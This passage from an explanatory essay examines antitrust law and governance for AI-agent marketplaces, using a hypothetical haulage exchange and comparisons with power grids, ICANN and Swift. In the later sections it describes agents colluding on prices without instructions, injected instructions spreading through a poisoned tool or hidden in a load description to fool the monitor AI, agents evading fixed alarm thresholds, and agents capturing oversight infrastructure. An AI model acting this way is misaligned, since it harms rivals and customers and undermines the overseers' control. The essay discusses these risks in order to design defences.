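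Courts are more tolerant when a joint market cannot work without a common rule. In 1918 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago Board of Trade rule that fixed the price of certain grain trades while the exchange was closed overnight. In 1979 the Court declined to treat a single licence covering the work of thousands of composers as automatically illegal, because no composer could have offered such a licence alone. The haulage exchange could argue that it needs some rule for dividing 60 loads among 80 equally cheap trucks. It would have more trouble defending a minimum price, since it can match trucks to loads without one.

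### Safety as a reason to cooperate

Competitors cannot justify limiting competition just by saying that it makes people safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. The same defence would fail if the hauliers agreed on a minimum price and argued that low prices make drivers skip their breaks. They could instead require proof that drivers take proper breaks.

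Companies can also use safety standards to exclude a competitor. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote it and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastics maker sued one of the steel companies and won in the Supreme Court in 1988. A large haulier could face a similar claim if it packed a committee to write a test that its small competitors would fail.

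On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow development together and put more effort into safety. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI said the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They argue that an agreement between rivals to slow development harms customers by making their subscriptions less valuable.

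According to a fuller version of the story by Huamani (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to a joint decision. To win, they must show that the companies reached an agreement, and public approval of an essay may not be enough to show that.

Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government in his essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

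A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks is narrower. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says it would let AI developers work together in good faith, but only to deal with certain security risks. It would give them an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to show that its conduct qualified. A related amendment, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would require notice to the antitrust authorities and internal controls to prevent shared information from being used for other purposes. This kind of protection might one day help exchanges warn each other about a hijacked agent, but it would not cover an agreement on haulage prices.

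In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a survey of antitrust experts on agreements to slow AI development. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and warned against asking officials to weigh lost competition against unrelated benefits. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

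The authorities currently offer little guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about this when it asked for specific advice on AI safety. The authorities began a joint inquiry into new guidelines in 2026.

### How European rules differ

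EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring a benefit such as technical progress, customers must receive a fair share of that benefit, the restriction must be necessary to achieve it, and enough competition must remain. This gives companies a clearer way to defend a useful restriction than American law does, though they have to prove that all four conditions are met.

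The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more detailed than anything now in force in the United States. The Commission generally treats an exchange of competitors' future prices as illegal, even without proof that prices rose. For other information, it considers how old, detailed and public the data are and how few companies compete. The guidelines also cover exchanges through a shared platform or pricing program.

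In a Lithuanian case, the EU's top court applied this reasoning to automated messages. The booking system Eturas sent travel agencies a message in 2009 saying it would cap their online discounts at 3%, and then made larger discounts harder to give. The court held in 2016 that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined an illegal arrangement unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or otherwise rebutted the presumption, for example by regularly giving larger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. On the haulage exchange, an AI agent might read and obey such a message without anyone at the company knowing about it. The court has not decided whether the company would then be treated as knowing of the message.

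On technical standards, the Commission offers something close to a safe harbour. An agreement normally raises no concern if:

- anyone affected can take part in writing the standard
- the procedure is transparent
- nobody has to follow the standard
- everyone can obtain access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

Published formats such as MCP and A2A meet the third and fourth conditions fairly well, since they are optional and open to anyone. But an exchange's members must pass its admission test to trade, so the Commission would have to look at the test's actual effect on competition.

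In the United States, a 2004 statute lets a standards body that notifies the authorities of its work limit its antitrust liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The companies that take part in that work do not get this protection.

European law also makes it easier to challenge a refusal of access. In 2025 the EU's top court considered Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be illegal even if a competitor could survive without it. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. If A dominated its market and opened its exchange to outside hauliers, E would therefore have a better chance of winning access in Europe than under *Trinko*.

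### Terms that would reduce the risk

The haulage exchange should admit any haulier that meets its published criteria. The right to appeal against a refusal also matters legally. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative of stationery shops did not automatically break the law by expelling a member without a hearing. But it suggested a stricter approach for a group with market power or exclusive control of something its competitors need. An exchange that handled most of a region's freight could be such a group.

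Open admission makes it more important to keep members' data apart. The operator and the market monitor need to see every offer, but E's agent should see only E's records and public information. The same rule should apply to companies that supply agents. The landlord Willow Bridge agreed to a version of this rule in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026). Its own pricing software cannot pool private data from buildings with different owners, and if it buys software from a company other than RealPage, it must generally get a certificate that the product complies. Hauliers could ask developers to certify that an agent working for B does not share memory with one working for C.

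The operator should not suggest asking prices to anyone. It can publish the last clearing price and the number of loads available, because hauliers and shippers both need these to plan. It should not tell the four cheaper hauliers that they could all ask 109. If outside companies sell pricing advice on the exchange, each haulier should set its own limits and be free to ignore the advice. These terms probably won't prevent every kind of coordination, since agents in the experiments kept prices high without instructions, so the monitor would still be needed.

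The founders should also show the rulebook to the authorities before the exchange opens. The Justice Department can say in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. The European Commission sometimes gives informal guidance on new questions, though companies there normally assess their own agreements. None of these stops a customer from suing, and the RealPage litigation shows that states and customers can pursue their own claims even after a federal settlement.

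Early review would be most useful for the rules that look most anticompetitive to outsiders, such as proportional sharing, caps on offers, and limits on how many loads an agent can accept. The exchange should explain why it needs each rule and whether a milder one would work. If the authorities object to the cap on offers, the founders can remove it before any haulier has made an offer under it.

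## How far does the comparison with electricity hold?

Most of the rules suggested for the haulage exchange come from the grid, and some of those exist only because of how electricity behaves. For example, a power plant feeds one network, but a haulier's agent can offer trucks on two exchanges at once. Such differences weaken the case for a single operator, but most of the case for a neutral one still holds. The participating agents might also gain control of the exchange themselves, a danger that grid operators have never faced.

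### Physics and contracts

Electricity follows the physics of the whole network, whatever contract a power plant and its customer sign. Knowledge Problem's *A New Power Grid for a New Technological Era* gives this as the reason the grid cannot simply become another internet. Anyone can launch an internet application without asking the companies that own the cables. On the grid, a sale between two companies can overload a line that neither of them owns, so an operator has to manage congestion, voltage and frequency, which contracts between pairs of companies cannot do.

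Even so, the grid has never needed one controller for everything. Almost 30 organisations, called balancing authorities, each manage part of the network that serves the American West, according to *Wild Wild Flows* (Lestina, 2026). They also trade power and help one another. *Market reforms bolster grid, may lower costs this winter* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC expects better coordination in the West to make up for some of the hydropower lost to low water in the Colorado River basin. Physics requires one controller in each area and close cooperation between neighbours, but not a monopoly over the whole network.

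AI agents need even less central control than an electricity grid does. If two exchanges set different prices for the same route, no equipment fails. The haulage exchange therefore can't use the comparison with the grid to justify exclusive control over a region's freight.

Some faults would still spread, and they might be harder to contain than on the grid. Reid and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a popular software tool so that its answers contain hidden instructions. An agent that summarises one of these answers for another agent passes the instructions on, and within hours the instructions are running at dozens of companies that have never dealt with each other. A grid operator can isolate a damaged line by opening a switch, but suspending E's agent from one exchange would not stop instructions that also travel by email. Reliability rules for agents therefore have to cover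 the tools they share as well as the exchange.

### Using two exchanges at once

Haulier C could list its trucks on two exchanges and send more of them to the fairer one. Unhappy hauliers could also copy open-source matching software and restart it under new rules within days. Members that can leave this easily need a veto less than a power plant owner, who cannot move the plant to another grid. A small exchange with several competitors might not need its own regulator.

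But a competitor that copied the software would still lack the shippers, and an operator might forbid its members to use a competitor. Visa's member banks owned the card network until 2008, and for years their rules barred any member from issuing American Express or Discover cards. American courts struck down the ban in a case that ended in 2004. The haulage exchange's contract should let members trade elsewhere from the start, since a haulier will rarely try a competitor if it must first give up all its business on the exchange.

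### Across borders

A grid operator covers a fixed territory and usually answers to one main regulator. The haulage exchange might match a Polish haulier with a German shipper using an American model running on computers in Ireland. No single regulator covers all of them, but the country where the operator is based can have a great deal of power. Swift, which carries payment instructions between banks around the world, is based in Belgium. In 2012 it cut off Iranian banks because EU sanctions required it to, even though banks in many other countries could still legally deal with them.

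*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on markets for AI agents, calls for common international safety standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. It leaves open whether these markets will cross borders freely or stay within national economies.

In the meantime, companies have to rely on contracts for some of what FERC does on the grid. The outside arbitrator proposed for the exchange suits this role, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. An arbitrator has no power over companies that never signed the contract. But their trucks, unlike their agents, are always in some country, where a transport regulator can stop them.

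### Loads are not megawatt-hours

One megawatt-hour is as good as another at the same place and time. Power at noon differs in value from power at 7 p.m., as Knowledge Problem points out, but grid operators can set a separate price for each hour and location. Truckloads differ in many more ways, which makes the grid's tests for market power less reliable when applied to freight.

Suppose 12 of the 60 loads are fresh fish, and only B and D have refrigerated trucks, eight each. If the monitor counts all 120 trucks, it will find that the shippers can do without any one haulier. But they need both B and D for the fish, because each can carry only eight of the 12 loads. B could charge what it liked for fish and still look harmless in the overall count. The monitor would need to test each kind of load separately, and some kinds might have only one haulier.

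Jobs such as drafting a contract or designing a part vary too much for a single clearing price. The operator would have to rank agents by quality, and rankings are where the exchange's owner can most easily favour itself without anyone being able to prove it. The grid's auctions and price caps would be less useful in an exchange for this kind of work, but a neutral operator would be even more important.

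### Rules that take months, behaviour that changes overnight

A change to a grid operator's tariff normally requires sixty days' notice, and the power plants it governs change slowly too, but a model developer can alter how thousands of agents bid with a single update. An agent's test results also go out of date because the agents around it change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of others and, six months later, competes with dozens for the same slots.

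A rulebook that listed every forbidden bidding pattern would therefore soon be obsolete. Rules about results should last longer. For example, a rule that stops a haulier from accepting more loads than it has trucks will work whichever model the haulier uses.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed alarm level, so they recommend alarms that change and that participants cannot see. This conflicts with Wolak's advice to announce in advance what will trigger a price cap. The exchange could follow both recommendations by publishing what it forbids and the penalty, while keeping secret the signs that lead the monitor to investigate.

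### Which functions favour a single provider?

A service is a natural monopoly if one provider can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Transmission lines are the standard example. Knowledge Problem argues that technology has stopped other parts of the grid from being natural monopolies. A household battery was once too small to be worth coordinating, but software can now pool thousands of them. Whether a function still needs central control depends on whether one organisation can coordinate it more cheaply than markets and contracts can. By that standard, running the grid reliably from moment to moment still needs central control.

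Several pressures push agents towards a single coordination layer. Shippers prefer the exchange with the most trucks, and hauliers prefer the one with the most shippers. A good delivery record on one exchange helps little on another that has no access to it. Companies don't want to pay for the same identity check twice. These pressures affect some functions much more than others.

**Identity.** Suppose it costs 200 to check a haulier's identity, and five hauliers each join three exchanges. Checking every haulier at every exchange costs 3,000, while checking each haulier once costs 1,000. If the exchanges accept one another's checks, they can save 2,000 without a monopoly. Websites already work this way, because browsers trust certificates from many issuers. One issuer, Let's Encrypt, made certificates free and automatic. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for agents, and nobody with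 both the authority and the money to create one.

Issuers would still have to share some information. If one cancels E's credentials, the others need to know. They would also have to compare records to catch a company that poses as many companies (a Sybil attack), because it could register with several issuers to avoid detection. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

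The same trick can corrupt a shared reputation record, since one company's agents can praise each other. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when summarising reports. Exchanges should send C's record of late deliveries directly to one another, because C might leave out the bad months if it carried the record itself.

**Discovery** is the easiest function to divide, because directories can copy each other's entries and an agent can search several. Competition might also improve the directories. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research that found signs of AI authorship on 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. A directory that checked these tools carefully would offer something an open list does not.

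**Matching** benefits most from size. Suppose the 60 loads are split between two exchanges. Hauliers A and B have joined the first, where shippers want 50 trucks, and the other hauliers have joined the second, where shippers want 10. As before, A asks 110 and every other haulier asks 100.

| Exchange | Trucks available | Loads | Clearing price | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange for everyone | 120 | 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
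| First of two: A and B | 70 | 50 | 110 | 5,500 |
| Second of two: C, D and E | 50 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The split costs shippers 500 an hour, because the first exchange has to use 20 of A's trucks while 40 cheaper ones stand idle on the second. If every haulier joined both exchanges, this cost would disappear, but C might sell the same truck twice unless the exchanges shared a record of which trucks were booked. Even without such a record, the advantage of size has limits, because hauliers in Perth gain nothing from sharing an exchange with shippers in Paris. Matching may therefore be a reason to have one exchange per region, but not one for the world.

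Several payment networks can coexist, as they do in shops that accept more than one kind of card. The case for a single provider is stronger in clearing, which means working out what each company owes after many trades. If B owes C 100 on one exchange and C owes B 90 on another, a clearing house that sees both debts can settle them with one payment of 10 from B to C. Because payments are fewer and smaller, members need less cash on hand, and a company that fails leaves fewer debts.

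**Incident response** requires a way for operators to coordinate more than it requires a common operator. When a bad tool spreads from one exchange to the next, each operator can halt its own market, but they need to act together. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to plan for this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a halt across several platforms. A small team could help by passing on warnings and rehearsing joint halts, without running any of the exchanges.

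### Two markets in the American West

The cost of dividing a market has become a practical question in the western United States, where the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) is setting up a market called Markets+ to compete with CAISO's Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM). The border between two such systems is called a seam. Power can cross it, but neither market's software has full information about the other side, so cheap plants may stand idle while expensive ones nearby run. Borders between balancing authorities already cause detours. Lestina reported that during a hot spell in October, power from New Mexico appears to have reached California by a northern route through several other systems instead of more directly through Arizona.

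*Market boundaries matter* (Bueno and Gomanie, 2026) presents a study that the authors' organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, commissioned from Aurora Energy Research. Aurora measured how often power flowed the wrong way across borders between eastern markets, from the expensive side to the cheap one. It used these results to estimate what similar borders would cost the West in 2032. A single market would cost $17.44 billion a year to run, while separate markets would cost $18.62 billion with good coordination and $19.46 billion with poor coordination.

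By these figures, good coordination recovers about 40% of the cost of division without a merger. But it can be very hard to achieve. PJM, MISO and SPP have spent more than 22 years trying to agree on a new method for sharing capacity at their borders. Mistakes at the border between MISO and SPP added $119 million to the cost of congestion in 2022.

The model's savings are also only a forecast. *Oregonians Could Pay Less for Electricity* (Megaw, 2026) reports that PacifiCorp, a utility that joined EDAM, had seen $5.42 million in gross benefits by the end of July. That figure covers one company for less than three months, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Aurora's estimate.

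Aurora's model could not measure whether competition makes operators behave better. Some evidence comes from a choice made by the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that supplies about a third of the Northwest's electricity. In May 2025 it chose Markets+ even though EDAM offered greater financial benefits, partly because it preferred SPP's governance. *Bonneville’s proposed decision to join the Southwest Power Pool’s Markets+* (2026) confirmed that direction in March.

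Then Travis Kavulla, who had criticised PJM's governance in 2019, became the agency's head. In September he told ROWE, the new body that will oversee EDAM, that he would propose a switch to EDAM if ROWE adopted certain measures, including independent leadership, a larger role for market participants and protection against unilateral action by a state, according to Utility Dive's *Bonneville eyes switch to CAISO’s EDAM from Southwest Power Pool’s Markets+* (2026). Bonneville planned to publish a draft decision by the end of the year.

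Kavulla's letter shows why a large user might accept a smaller market to get better rules. Without Bonneville, average demand is 48 gigawatts in EDAM and 19 in Markets+, but he argued that governance matters most in a crisis, when political appointees might override the normal procedures or officials might quietly favour local companies in a complicated market. The American Public Power Association also quotes his concern about Bonneville's lines, which connect to 18 other balancing authorities. With two markets using the same lines, Bonneville might have to hold back some of the lines' capacity to keep the system safe.

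A second haulage exchange would strengthen A's threat to leave with its 40 trucks, but it would do little for E, because an exchange could easily do without E's ten trucks. Competition between exchanges is therefore a poor substitute for rules that protect small members.

### Internet names and bank messages

Other shared systems may be better models than the grid for some of these functions. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the endings of internet addresses, such as .com and .org. Its main strength is that it limits its monopoly to the single list of endings that the internet needs. Different organisations run the individual endings, and many retailers compete to sell names under them. A body for agents' identities could likewise keep the list of trusted issuers and let those issuers check the agents' identities.

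ICANN has been less successful at protecting the people who depend on its decisions. In 2019 it removed the limits on what the operator of .org could charge, although most of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. Later that year, the operator's non-profit parent agreed to sell the operator to a private investment firm for $1.135 billion. ICANN blocked the sale in 2020, after California's attorney general objected. The charities and other groups using .org could comment on the price limits, as anyone could, but had very little control over the result.

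Swift belongs to the banks that use it and periodically reallocates its shares according to how much each bank uses the network, so an early member can't keep a large stake just because it joined first. By contrast, the Agentic AI Foundation's first eight Platinum members took every guaranteed board seat.

Swift's worst known failure came from weak security at a member bank. In 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank, sent false payment orders over Swift and stole $81 million. Swift had left each bank to protect its own connection, and the thieves didn't need to break into its central network. It introduced mandatory security controls afterwards. An agent exchange could make the same mistake if it checked that an offer came from a particular company's agent but not whether someone had hijacked that agent.

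ICANN and Swift are better comparisons for identity and messaging than for matching. Neither decides each hour which of its users gets the business, so neither has had to manage the conflict that a haulage exchange would create between its owners.

### Could the exchange do without an operator?

Some designers want software to apply the rules so that nobody has to run the system. They rely on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and on smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that make payments automatically when set conditions are met. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes dividing power among three parts of the system. One sets the rules for a task, another carries it out on protected hardware, and a third checks the result before releasing it. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised autonomous organisation that acts as a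 court and whose members make decisions through the blockchain.

This would address a real problem by preventing an agent from assessing its own work. However, Ruan works for the foundation that promotes the system, and the main example, a payment across several countries, is a design rather than a running service.

Automatic rules would help the haulage exchange enforce simple promises. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit before taking on important tasks and lose it if they behave badly. If the exchange required 500 for each load, the deposit could compensate a shipper when a truck failed to appear. But E would have to tie up 5,000 to fill its ten trucks, which earn it only 150. Although the rule would be the same for every haulier, it would be much harder on E than on A.

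A program also can't check whether the fish arrived fresh. Tomašev and colleagues propose AI judges for tasks too complicated for a smart contract to assess. They want independent bodies to supply the judges, test them and protect them from manipulation. Someone would have to choose those bodies and hear complaints about them, which is much of what an operator does.

People have also had to step in when the code itself was wrong. In 2016 an attacker took digital currency worth roughly $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. A flaw in the fund's code had allowed the withdrawals. Most of Ethereum's users adopted a change to the ledger that returned the money, while a minority carried on with the old version. Splitting let the minority keep to its principles, but a haulage exchange couldn't split so neatly, because a truck can't deliver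 one load under the old ledger and a different one under the new.

Blockchain contracts could hold deposits or keep a record that no single company can secretly change. They replace some of an operator's routine work, but people still have to decide what to do when the rules produce a result nobody intended.

### When the agents capture the operator

Grid operators have long had to deal with companies that try to control the grid's rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds the danger that AI agents themselves could persuade an engineer or rewrite the software that coordinates them, which a power plant can't do.

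Tomašev and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from many specialised agents that trade skills, even if no single agent has general abilities. They want to control such a group through the market where its agents trade, using a central register of identities, limits on computing power and automatic halts. But whoever controlled these safeguards could switch them off or turn them against others, and they warn that powerful people or the group of agents itself might do this.

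Agents could gradually take over shared infrastructure. Reid and colleagues describe a cycle in which more capable agents negotiate better deals, use the profits to buy more computing power and become more capable still. Agents with good reputations could also attract more business, which would bring them more good reviews. Agents already write many of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues stress that nobody has yet seen agents take over shared infrastructure at scale.

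The most vulnerable part of the haulage exchange might be the monitor's AI. An agent could hide an instruction in the description of a load, telling the AI to ignore the agent's offers or to report E for fraud. If the AI could suspend members by itself, an agent that fooled it could remove its competitors. The exchange could let the AI slow down a suspicious agent for a few minutes but require a person to confirm a suspension. People can be fooled or overwhelmed too, so that person should check the original records, not only the AI's summary.

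Dividing the functions among several bodies would also limit the damage, because whoever controlled the identity register would not also control payments. Tomašev and colleagues see the same tension between central oversight and decentralised markets, but they leave the solution to future work. Separate bodies would offer little protection if they all relied on the same AI model, because a trick that worked on one could work on all of them.

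The exchange could still adopt one precaution from the grid. Some power plants can start without outside electricity, so that operators can rebuild the system after a total blackout. Similarly, the exchange could keep an offline copy of its software, rules and membership list that no agent can reach. If agents gained control of the live system, the staff could halt it and restart from that copy.
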